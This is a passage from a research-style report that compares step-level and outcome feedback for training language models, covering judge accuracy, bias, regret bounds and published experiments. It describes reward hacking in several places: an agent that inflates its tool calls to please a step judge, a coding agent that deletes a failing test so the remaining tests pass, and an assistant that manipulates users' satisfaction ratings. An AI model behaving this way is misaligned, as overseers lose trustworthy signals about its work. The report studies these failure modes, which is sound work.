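| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiads) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Annotators agree less about flawed solutions partly because they must also agree on where the error is. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each of 3,595 science and logic solutions, which averaged 13.7 steps. Annotators who disagreed read one another's reasons and could change their minds, in up to two rounds. After these rounds, and after the researchers had discarded about 15% of the solutions, all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the rest.

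Panels like these remove one person's slips but not a mistake that most annotators share. The marking rules also matter, because a step after the first error may follow correctly from a false premise, and annotators can reasonably disagree about whether it is wrong. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by asking only for the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead labels the text up to each step, so every label from the first error onward is negative. For a ten-step solution whose first error is at step 4, the first rule gives one bad mark and the second gives seven. A learner that adds up marks would record seven times as much harm under the second rule, however careful the annotators were.

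### How accurate model judges are

The usual score on these tests, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the judge correctly locates the error and the share of correct solutions that it accepts, so a judge that accepts every solution scores 0.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent Olympiad-level problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions, and human experts spent over 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. A step passed only if it was correct, was properly justified and didn't rely on an earlier mistake. A dash in the table means the judge wasn't part of that test.

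| Judge | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.6 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 78.3 | 37.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5, extended reasoning | 80.1 | 58.9 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, extended reasoning | 84.4 | 64.4 | – |

Accuracy in school and competition mathematics is therefore weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere. Most of the 13 process reward models that Sun and colleagues tested were trained only on mathematics, and the best of them scored 37.4 on science and logic. Scores on ProcessBench may be close to their ceiling, because OpenAI's o1-mini already scored 87.9 in 2024 and Zheng and colleagues warn that some of the benchmark's labels may be wrong.

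A related test, PRMBench, also measures other things, such as how sensitive a judge is to errors. Pisano and Navigli (2026) note in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that PRMBench draws on PRM800K, so they exclude models trained on that dataset. A language model inserted PRMBench's errors into correct solutions, and Pandit and colleagues point out that such errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own.

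Human labels still matter for training a judge. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a model trained with large-scale step supervision had the best overall result on ProcessBench, while one trained on automatically guessed step labels scored very low.

### Random or systematic

Sometimes a judge's errors are systematic but cost no more than a constant factor. Suppose each step is either harmful or harmless, and a judge misses a share m of harmful steps and flags a share f of harmless ones, whichever option produced them. An option that does harm with probability q then gets an average score of

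f + (1 − m − f)q.

As long as m + f is below 1, the scores keep the options in the right order, but judgment errors multiply the differences between scores by 1 − m − f. True regret is therefore measured regret divided by 1 − m − f, with no added term proportional to T.

Pandit and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct steps a judge accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects. The factor 1 − m − f is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. GPT-5's balanced accuracy on single steps was 86.5%, so the factor is 0.73 and regret is about 1.4 times as high as with perfect scores. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's was 55.8%, which makes regret 8.6 times as high. In the ten-step example, that raises the order of regret from 28,300 to about 243,000, close to the worst-case 283,000 for a perfectly accurate total score. Below 55%, step scores give higher regret than that total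 score. We calculated these effects on regret ourselves, assuming the judge misses every kind of error equally often.

Judges miss some kinds of error more often than others. Sun and colleagues sorted errors by type and counted how often each judge passed the first wrong step after correctly accepting the steps before it. From their figures we calculate that GPT-5.5, with extended reasoning off, passed 66% of the calculation errors it reached but only 18% of the errors that contradicted facts in the question. Suppose one way of taking a step leads to a calculation error 20% of the time, and another contradicts facts in the question 10% of the time. Ignoring false alarms, the judge marks 6.8% of steps wrong for the first way and 8.2% for the second. The learner therefore settles on the first way, although it produces errors twice as often, and more judgments make that choice more likely.

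Judges differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. In that test, the four best process reward models most often missed knowledge errors, while the four best general language models most often missed calculation errors. Process reward models also tended to overlook errors, whereas general models tended to flag correct steps. GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the real error in 41.7% of flawed solutions.

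On Hard2Verify, the weaker judges accepted almost every step. Pandit and colleagues examined where one of the better open models disagreed with the human graders and found that it accepted claims with incomplete proofs. In one case, the solution stated a general result but checked it for only one input. In another, a proof by cases left out a case.

Pandit and colleagues also tested whether repeated judgments help. They collected 32 judgments of each solution from gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, at its lowest reasoning setting, and had random groups of 4 to 16 judgments vote on every step. Voting barely improved on a single judgment. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 judgments, each with a 75% chance of being right, would be right 98% of the time. Longer reasoning did help, raising the model's F1 on single steps from 59.7 to 70.9. They suggest that judging steps is a sequential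 task, so several rushed judgments can't replace a careful one.

A model may repeat the same error whenever it judges a given step, but such errors could still cancel across responses if they fell equally on good and bad options. Voting therefore can't show whether β is large. The differences between error types and the acceptance of incomplete proofs are better evidence, because some options lead to those errors more often than others. They suggest that a substantial part of the error is systematic.

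### Why training makes β larger

An AI company might estimate β before training by comparing a judge's scores with careful human scores on a sample of responses. This estimate will usually be too low, because training moves the model towards whatever the judge underrates.

Suppose the eight options at a step are equally harmful, and the judge's fixed errors on them scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Before training, the model uses all eight about equally, so the average error is near zero. Training then shifts the model towards the option with the lowest score. The lowest of eight such errors averages −0.071, so the judge now underestimates the step's harm by 0.071 on average. With 1,000 options, the underestimate would be 0.16. If the options' true harms vary as much as the errors do, the model ends up with an option that is on average 0.021 more harmful than the best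 of the eight. Over ten such steps, that adds an average of 0.21 to the harm of every response.

A judge can have a small average error on a sample and still badly misjudge a rare option, which the model then learns to take. Suppose the model takes one option in one response out of 1,000, and that option does harm of 1 but gets a score of 0. A sample of 1,000 responses contains it about once, so it adds only about 0.001 to the judge's average error on the sample. If the other options score 0.1 on average, and the learner uses the learning rate set for a million responses (about 0.0007), then after about 96,000 responses the model takes the harmful option half the time, and that share keeps rising.

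The model can also produce text unlike what the judge was trained on. Prefixes rarely recur, so a reward model must score many that were not in its training data. Pan and colleagues explain that these prefixes become less like that data as training changes the policy. They add that even a slight rephrasing produces an unfamiliar prefix, which helps explain why rephrasing can change a score.

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the usual tests measure whether a judge can locate errors or rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, but not what happens once a system optimises its text against the judge. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small model on step scores. The scores rose steeply while accuracy stayed at 4% or below.

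A more capable model may also make errors that are harder to catch. In Hard2Verify, all three judges that Pandit and colleagues compared had the least trouble catching errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models being judged. Errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro were the hardest to catch, even for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

One remedy is to have a model judge every step during training and a person also judge a random 1% of them. On those steps, the learner adds 100 times the difference between the two scores (the person's minus the model's) to the model's score. On average the result equals the person's score, so the model's bias becomes random error, though the person's own bias remains. We estimate that if the model is completely wrong on 5% of steps, the noise term V grows about sixfold and the bound grows by a factor of about 2.4. Using only the person's scores would multiply the bound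 by ten.

### A single score can be biased too

The crossing points above assume that a whole-response score is off by only 0.05. A judge who checks only the final answer can be off by much more, because a solution with a correct answer gets a perfect score even when its reasoning is wrong. In ProcessBench, 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer contained a reasoning error, and the share rose with problem difficulty.

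Whether an answer-only judge is wrong to accept a flawed solution with a right answer depends on what the user needs. Flawed reasoning does not harm someone who wants only the number, but it is part of the harm if the response is a proof, or advice whose reasoning people will reuse. If a flawed solution does harm of 1, the answer-only judge is off by about 0.52 on average for Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, and b must be at least that large. In the ten-step example, the step-score bound is then smaller than the answer-only bound for every T as long as β is at most 0.05. Similarly, if a coding agent deletes a failing test, an overseer who checks only that the remaining tests pass sees no harm.

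Step judges can inherit the same bias if they learn from final answers. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 process reward model, learned to rate a step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. Zheng and colleagues object that a flawed step can still lead to a right answer, which makes the training labels unreliable on hard problems. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows that another model, trained only indirectly on final outcomes, can keep giving high scores after a fatal error.

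A judge who reads every step before giving one verdict avoids much of this bias. Pandit and colleagues derived whole-response verdicts from step verdicts by rejecting any response with a rejected step. Balanced accuracy was higher on whole responses than on single steps for 28 of their 29 judges, including GPT-5 (89.7% against 86.5%). A judge who places an error at step 5 when it is at step 4 gets two steps wrong but still correctly rejects the response. In such cases b can be well below kβ, and whole-response scores can give the smaller bound once there are enough responses.

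## What training with step-level feedback has shown

According to the earlier sections, step scores should help more on long responses than on short ones, and their advantage should be smaller when measured per label than per response. If step scores are biased, they can eventually do worse than whole-response scores. Since 2022, researchers have trained language models with both kinds of feedback. Their experiments test these predictions only indirectly because they did not measure regret.

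### Grade-school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and reported two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of 1,319 test problems that the model gets wrong. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step, according to annotators who checked 200 solutions per model. For example, one solution reached the right answer after claiming that "there are 2 days in a day".

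The answer-trained reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. The step-trained reward model learned to predict whether every step so far was right. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Reasoning error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on right answers | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Imitation of human solutions | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Imitation, answer-trained model picks the solution | 4.4 | 14.8 |
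| Imitation, step-trained model picks the solution | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on answer-trained scores | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on step-trained scores | 3.8 | 12.9 |

The model that learned only from correct final answers matched the final-answer accuracy of the model trained to imitate complete worked solutions, but it made nearly twice as many reasoning errors. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of step scores, because the imitating model learned from full solutions, not from scores on individual steps.

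Comparing the two reward models does test step scores, and the models performed about equally. Their results, 12.7% and 12.9%, differ by about three problems. The reasoning error rates are too noisy to separate the models. The 3.4% rate becomes 0% if both annotators must agree that a step is wrong, and 6.8% if one is enough.

Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The answer-trained model used 96 sampled solutions per problem, or by our count about 680,000 automatic answer checks. These counts alone don't show that step labels were more useful per label, because the step-trained model started from the answer-trained model's weights and so benefited from both.

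The model trained on answer labels also learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time but the answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can raise the outcome score, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting satisfaction.

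### Harder problems and more labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI made the comparison on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and trained only the reward models. A fixed language model generated many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model selected one solution per problem.

In the larger experiment, the step-trained model learned from the roughly 800,000 human labels of PRM800K. The answer-trained model learned from 100 solutions per problem, which we estimate at 1.2 million automatic labels. The step-trained model did better for every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew with that number. On 234 recent exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 candidates each, the step-trained model solved 72.9% and the answer-trained model solved 63.8%.

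On the easiest MATH problems, the answer-trained model got slightly worse as the number of candidates grew, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it rated above the correct ones. Picking the best of many candidates is a mild form of optimising against a judge, and the step judge was more robust to it here.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of step-level feedback, because people labelled the steps while a program checked the answers, and the annotators saw mostly convincing wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues estimate that step labelling is 2.6 times as data-efficient when solutions are chosen this way as when they are chosen at random.

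A smaller experiment removes most of these differences. The large step-trained model stood in for the annotators, and small reward models learned from identical sets of solutions under three kinds of label:

- step labels up to the first mistake
- one verdict per solution, derived from the same step labels
- an automatic check of the final answer.

The training sets ranged from one to 200 solutions per problem. Lightman and colleagues then used each small model to select from 500 candidate solutions per test problem. Models trained on step labels gave the highest accuracy at every data size.

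The design separates the same two terms as the bounds in the previous section. Step labels and derived verdicts come from the same judge and have the same errors, so the gap between their results measures the value of knowing where the first mistake is. The derived verdicts in turn outperform the answer check, which accepts right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and that gap measures bias in the whole-response score.

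Lightman and colleagues attribute the value of locating errors to the difficulty of the problems. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so learning that one more is wrong adds little. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, learning that a solution is wrong gives about 0.07 bits of information. Learning which of ten steps failed first adds 3.3 bits if all ten were equally likely. Approval verdicts in the flat part of the sigmoid also give little information. Longer solutions fail more often, so the advantage of step labels should grow with length, but this experiment didn't vary length separately from difficulty.

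Step supervision kept its advantage as the amount of data grew within this range. According to Lightman and colleagues, a small amount of step supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which would explain the tie at DeepMind, and a larger amount of step supervision performs better. In theory, a biased step judge should eventually lose its advantage, but these experiments never trained the generator on the judge's scores, so the generator could not drift towards the judge's mistakes.

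### Scores for sentences

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained the generator in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. In their first experiment, GPT-2 large continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The judge was Perspective, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1.

With whole-text feedback, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. With sentence feedback, each sentence's reward was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it. If toxicity starts at 0.05 and goes to 0.10, 0.60 and 0.50 over three sentences, the rewards are −0.05, −0.50 and +0.10. The second sentence gets the largest penalty, and the third is rewarded for partly undoing the increase.

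These rewards add up to the starting rating minus the final one. Unless later rewards are discounted, both kinds of feedback therefore rank the possible continuations of a prompt identically, and they also use the same judge. This comparison is a cleaner test of semi-bandit feedback than either mathematics experiment because both learners are trained on the same objective, and one gets more detailed feedback.

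Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per test prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. These scores averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with feedback on whole texts, and 0.081 after training with feedback on each sentence. Sentence-level feedback also kept the text more fluent than whole-text feedback did, and reduced toxicity faster during training.

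The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so a few sentences per text were enough to produce a sizeable difference. The advantage per label is unknown because the comparison counts training steps, not classifier calls, and the sentence-level learner called the classifier once per sentence. The final evaluation also used Perspective, so exploiting the classifier's errors would have counted as an improvement.

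The second experiment compared two kinds of feedback that each took annotators about six minutes per question. For the first, they read answers written by a model called T5-large and marked three types of error: irrelevant or repetitive parts of sentences, false or unsupported sentences, and missing information in the answer as a whole. For the second, the same people ranked pairs of answers by overall quality. Wu and colleagues trained reward models on about 2,800 examples of each kind of feedback.

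Annotators then compared the resulting models on 200 test questions. They preferred the model trained with detailed feedback on 61 questions (30.5%) and the one trained with rankings on 49 (24.5%), and called the rest ties. We calculate that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time. There is stronger evidence that the model trained with detailed feedback made fewer factual errors.

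It isn't clear how much of this came from judging shorter pieces. The reward model for missing information also scores whole answers, yet it predicted human comparisons correctly 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the model of overall preference (chance would be 50%). So asking a more specific question helped even when the whole response was judged at once.

Annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed fairly well on whether a sentence contained one. Wu and colleagues chose their segments for that reason. The regret bounds favour short segments when they are no harder to judge, but here shorter segments would have made the labels less reliable.

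The scores for different error types also have to be combined. Wu and colleagues used a weighted sum and found that the scores conflicted. When they removed the relevance score, average answer length rose from 102 to 179 tokens because the model copied passages to avoid leaving anything out.

### Step rewards without step labels

Step labels from people are expensive, and since 2023 much of the research has tried to obtain step rewards from outcomes.

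One way to get step-level feedback is to control where the model starts. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) start the model near the end of a correct solution, let it finish, and check the answer. If only one step remains, a wrong answer means the mistake is in that step. Training then moves the starting point back towards the beginning. In an idealised problem, the time to learn a solution of N steps grows in proportion to N instead of exponentially.

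With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the method beat ordinary outcome-based reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points over eight reasoning tasks. Moving the starting point back in strict stages helped only a little, apparently because the model overfitted to the easy endings, so the final version mixes starting points throughout training. The method needs a correct worked solution for each problem, which is a detailed human label.

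A second approach infers step rewards from language-model probabilities. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) used answer checks on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. Its reward model is a language model, and the score for a response depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the reward model assigns to the response and the probability a reference model assigns to it. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so this logarithm is a sum over tokens, and each step's share is the sum over its own tokens. If the reward model assigns a step probability 0.3 and the reference model assigns it 0.1, the step's reward is ln 3, about 1.1, times a constant.

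Adding step-level training data did not improve results further. This fits Jia and colleagues' conclusion that step scores offer at most a modest statistical advantage on logged data. It also has the same weakness as their method, in that the outcome label checks only the sum of the step scores.

PRIME, a 2025 method, extends this to reinforcement learning. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes it as using the inferred reward for each token directly in training updates, instead of only to rank finished solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey later updated to cover PRIME, adds that the method combines these token rewards with the outcome reward and compares each response with the average of the others for the same prompt. The outcome reward matters because it doesn't depend on how the reward model divided credit among tokens.

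PRIME works only when outcomes are either right or wrong. For agents, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) instead uses comparisons between two attempts at the same task. It models these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, scoring each attempt by the sum of its step rewards, so the exponential factor that Jia and colleagues found may apply here too.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists methods that label steps by comparing them with one reference solution, by combining the verdicts of several prompts, or by letting the model assess its own reasoning. All of these methods reduce the need for human labels, but they make the bias of the step scores harder to determine.

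### The case for rewarding only outcomes

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of the outcome exists. Supervising with the correct final answer takes one to four tokens per question, while a worked solution takes hundreds. They recommend step feedback when no such measure exists, or when users need to rely on the reasoning itself, as students do.

*Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) argues against trained step judges for programming because labels are costly and few step judges are trained on code, in addition to the errors and exploits covered in earlier sections. The paper's method instead runs the code at each stage of a search. The model criticises its own attempt using the test results, and the search continues from the attempts with the best combined score. Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised the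 rate of correct programs by 26.9% on average. The method involves no training, so it provides no evidence about regret, but it shows that an environment can sometimes supply step feedback without a learned judge.

Safety can be a reason to use step feedback even if outcomes are easy to measure. Like Christiano in his email example, Uesato and colleagues worry that delayed ratings reward a system for influencing the person who gives them. If the user rates each action as it happens, later changes in the user's preferences don't affect the reward already given, so training doesn't encourage such influence, though it doesn't directly prevent it. This holds only if the user judges the action itself without waiting for its result.

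### An agent that learned to please its step judge

Zhao, Cao and Hu published a direct comparison on long agentic tasks in October 2026. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, they trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to edit film trailers. The tasks came in four types:

- content selection, which means choosing shots
- narrative sequencing, which means ordering them
- rough cut, which means deciding where each clip starts and ends
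- fine cut, which means adding sound and transitions.

Training used 716 tasks from 43 films and lasted 50 updates, and testing used 81 tasks from six other films.

The outcome-only version used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several responses to a task and gives every token in a response the same credit, based on how its outcome compares with the group's. In the other two versions, Gemini 3.8 Flash also scored every turn three times, and the average counted toward that turn's credit. One version gave these scores the same weight throughout training. The other kept the weight constant until update 20, then reduced it to zero by update 30. Zhao and colleagues then ran each trained model four times on every test task. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. We calculated the 0.46 for narrative sequencing from the overall average.

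| Task type | Untrained | Outcome only | Step scores throughout | Step scores phased out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All 81 tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

An agent trained with constant step scores did worse than one trained with outcome rewards on everything except fine cut. At first the step scores encouraged good habits, such as looking at the footage before editing. After about update 30, they kept rising while the outcome scores fell. The agent made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 with outcome rewards. It ran out of budget before delivering anything in 44% of attempts, compared with 0.3% with outcome rewards and 6.2% with phased-out step scores.

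This is roughly what the crossing bounds in the previous section predict, and they imply that a learner benefits from starting with step scores and then dropping them. The bounds don't determine when to switch. Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 after watching the constant-weight agent's outcome scores decline. An operator without a trustworthy outcome measure would have seen only the rising step scores.

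The results also fit the prediction about length. Fine cut averaged more than 60 turns under outcome-only training, and phased-out step scores improved on it by 45%. The other task types averaged 30 to 40 turns, and the largest improvement was 10%. But fine cut also had a different mix of good and bad turns. When Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the untrained model's turns, it rated 17% of fine-cut turns good and 36% bad, while in the other types good turns outnumbered bad ones by more than three to one. A single score is least informative for a response that mixes good and bad turns, whatever its length.

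The study gives no evidence that step-level feedback is better per label than outcome-only feedback. With constant step scores, the agent took 82 turns per test task. At three votes per turn, a response of that length needs about 250 judgments, while the outcome-only agent learned from one overall score per response.

For all of these figures, the repeated tests measure the same trained model four times, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs. Also, only 26 of the test tasks are fine cuts.

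Finer feedback was not always better. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model to imitate, token by token, a frozen copy of itself that had extra information. The overall score was 0.277, about the same as without training, when the extra information was a reference answer, and it fell to 0.044 when the extra information was advice on each turn.

Other agent studies also disagree about whether step-level feedback is needed. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which agents that operate software interfaces did better with step-level progress signals than with outcomes alone. They also cite a September 2026 paper by Pu and colleagues, which argues that outcome rewards can suffice for long tasks if the agent explores widely enough, and a proof by Sullivan and Koller that outcome-only GRPO, under mild assumptions, already contains an implicit step reward. As with totals in the multitask bandit,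 the intuition is that misplaced blame cancels out over many responses.

### What an experiment on regret would record

All of these studies report how good a model or reward model was at the end, or how quickly it improved, rather than cumulative harm. Suppose two learners each reduce harm per response linearly from 1 to 0.1, one over 100,000 responses and the other over 400,000. After a million responses they have the same final score, but the faster learner has caused 45,000 more units of harm than a policy that did 0.1 per response from the start, and the slower one has caused 180,000 more.

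The toxicity curves of Wu and colleagues come closest to measuring regret, because they track harm during training. But they show toxicity on separate test prompts, not in the responses the model produced while learning, and the same judge supplied both the reward and the plotted scores. No policy was learning in the experiments of Lightman and colleagues, so there was no regret to measure.

To measure regret, an experiment would need to record the harm of every response given during training, including exploratory ones, as scored by a judge not used in training. It would also need to run a reference policy on the same requests. The best policy in a large class is unknown, but the best final model from any arm of the experiment could serve as the reference. If there is a better policy that no arm found, this would understate the regret against it.

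Carefully grading a random sample of responses would be enough to tell step scores and totals apart. If harm per response has a standard deviation of 1, grading 10,000 responses out of a million estimates the average to within about 0.01. In the ten-step example, step scores and totals differed by at least 0.06 in average excess harm.

An experiment could test how the advantage depends on length by building responses from five independent subtasks in some runs and 20 in others. For a fixed number of responses, the ratio of regret with totals to regret with step scores should double from five subtasks to 20 if errors are independent, and quadruple if they are shared. Recording labels and reading time separately for each arm would show how much of the advantage remains at equal annotation effort.

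The runs would also have to be long enough to show the effect of bias. With constants set to one and β = 0.01, the noise and bias terms for ten-step responses are equal at 20,000 responses. On a log-log plot, regret that follows the bound would have a slope near 1/2 well before that point and near 1 well after it, though the actual change in slope could come much earlier or later.

The method that Lightman and colleagues used to save on annotators would make such an experiment affordable. A large reward model's step labels could serve as the true harms, and the experimenters could add errors of a chosen size before showing the labels to the learner. They would then know β exactly and could check whether regret starts to grow in proportion to T when the theory predicts it should.
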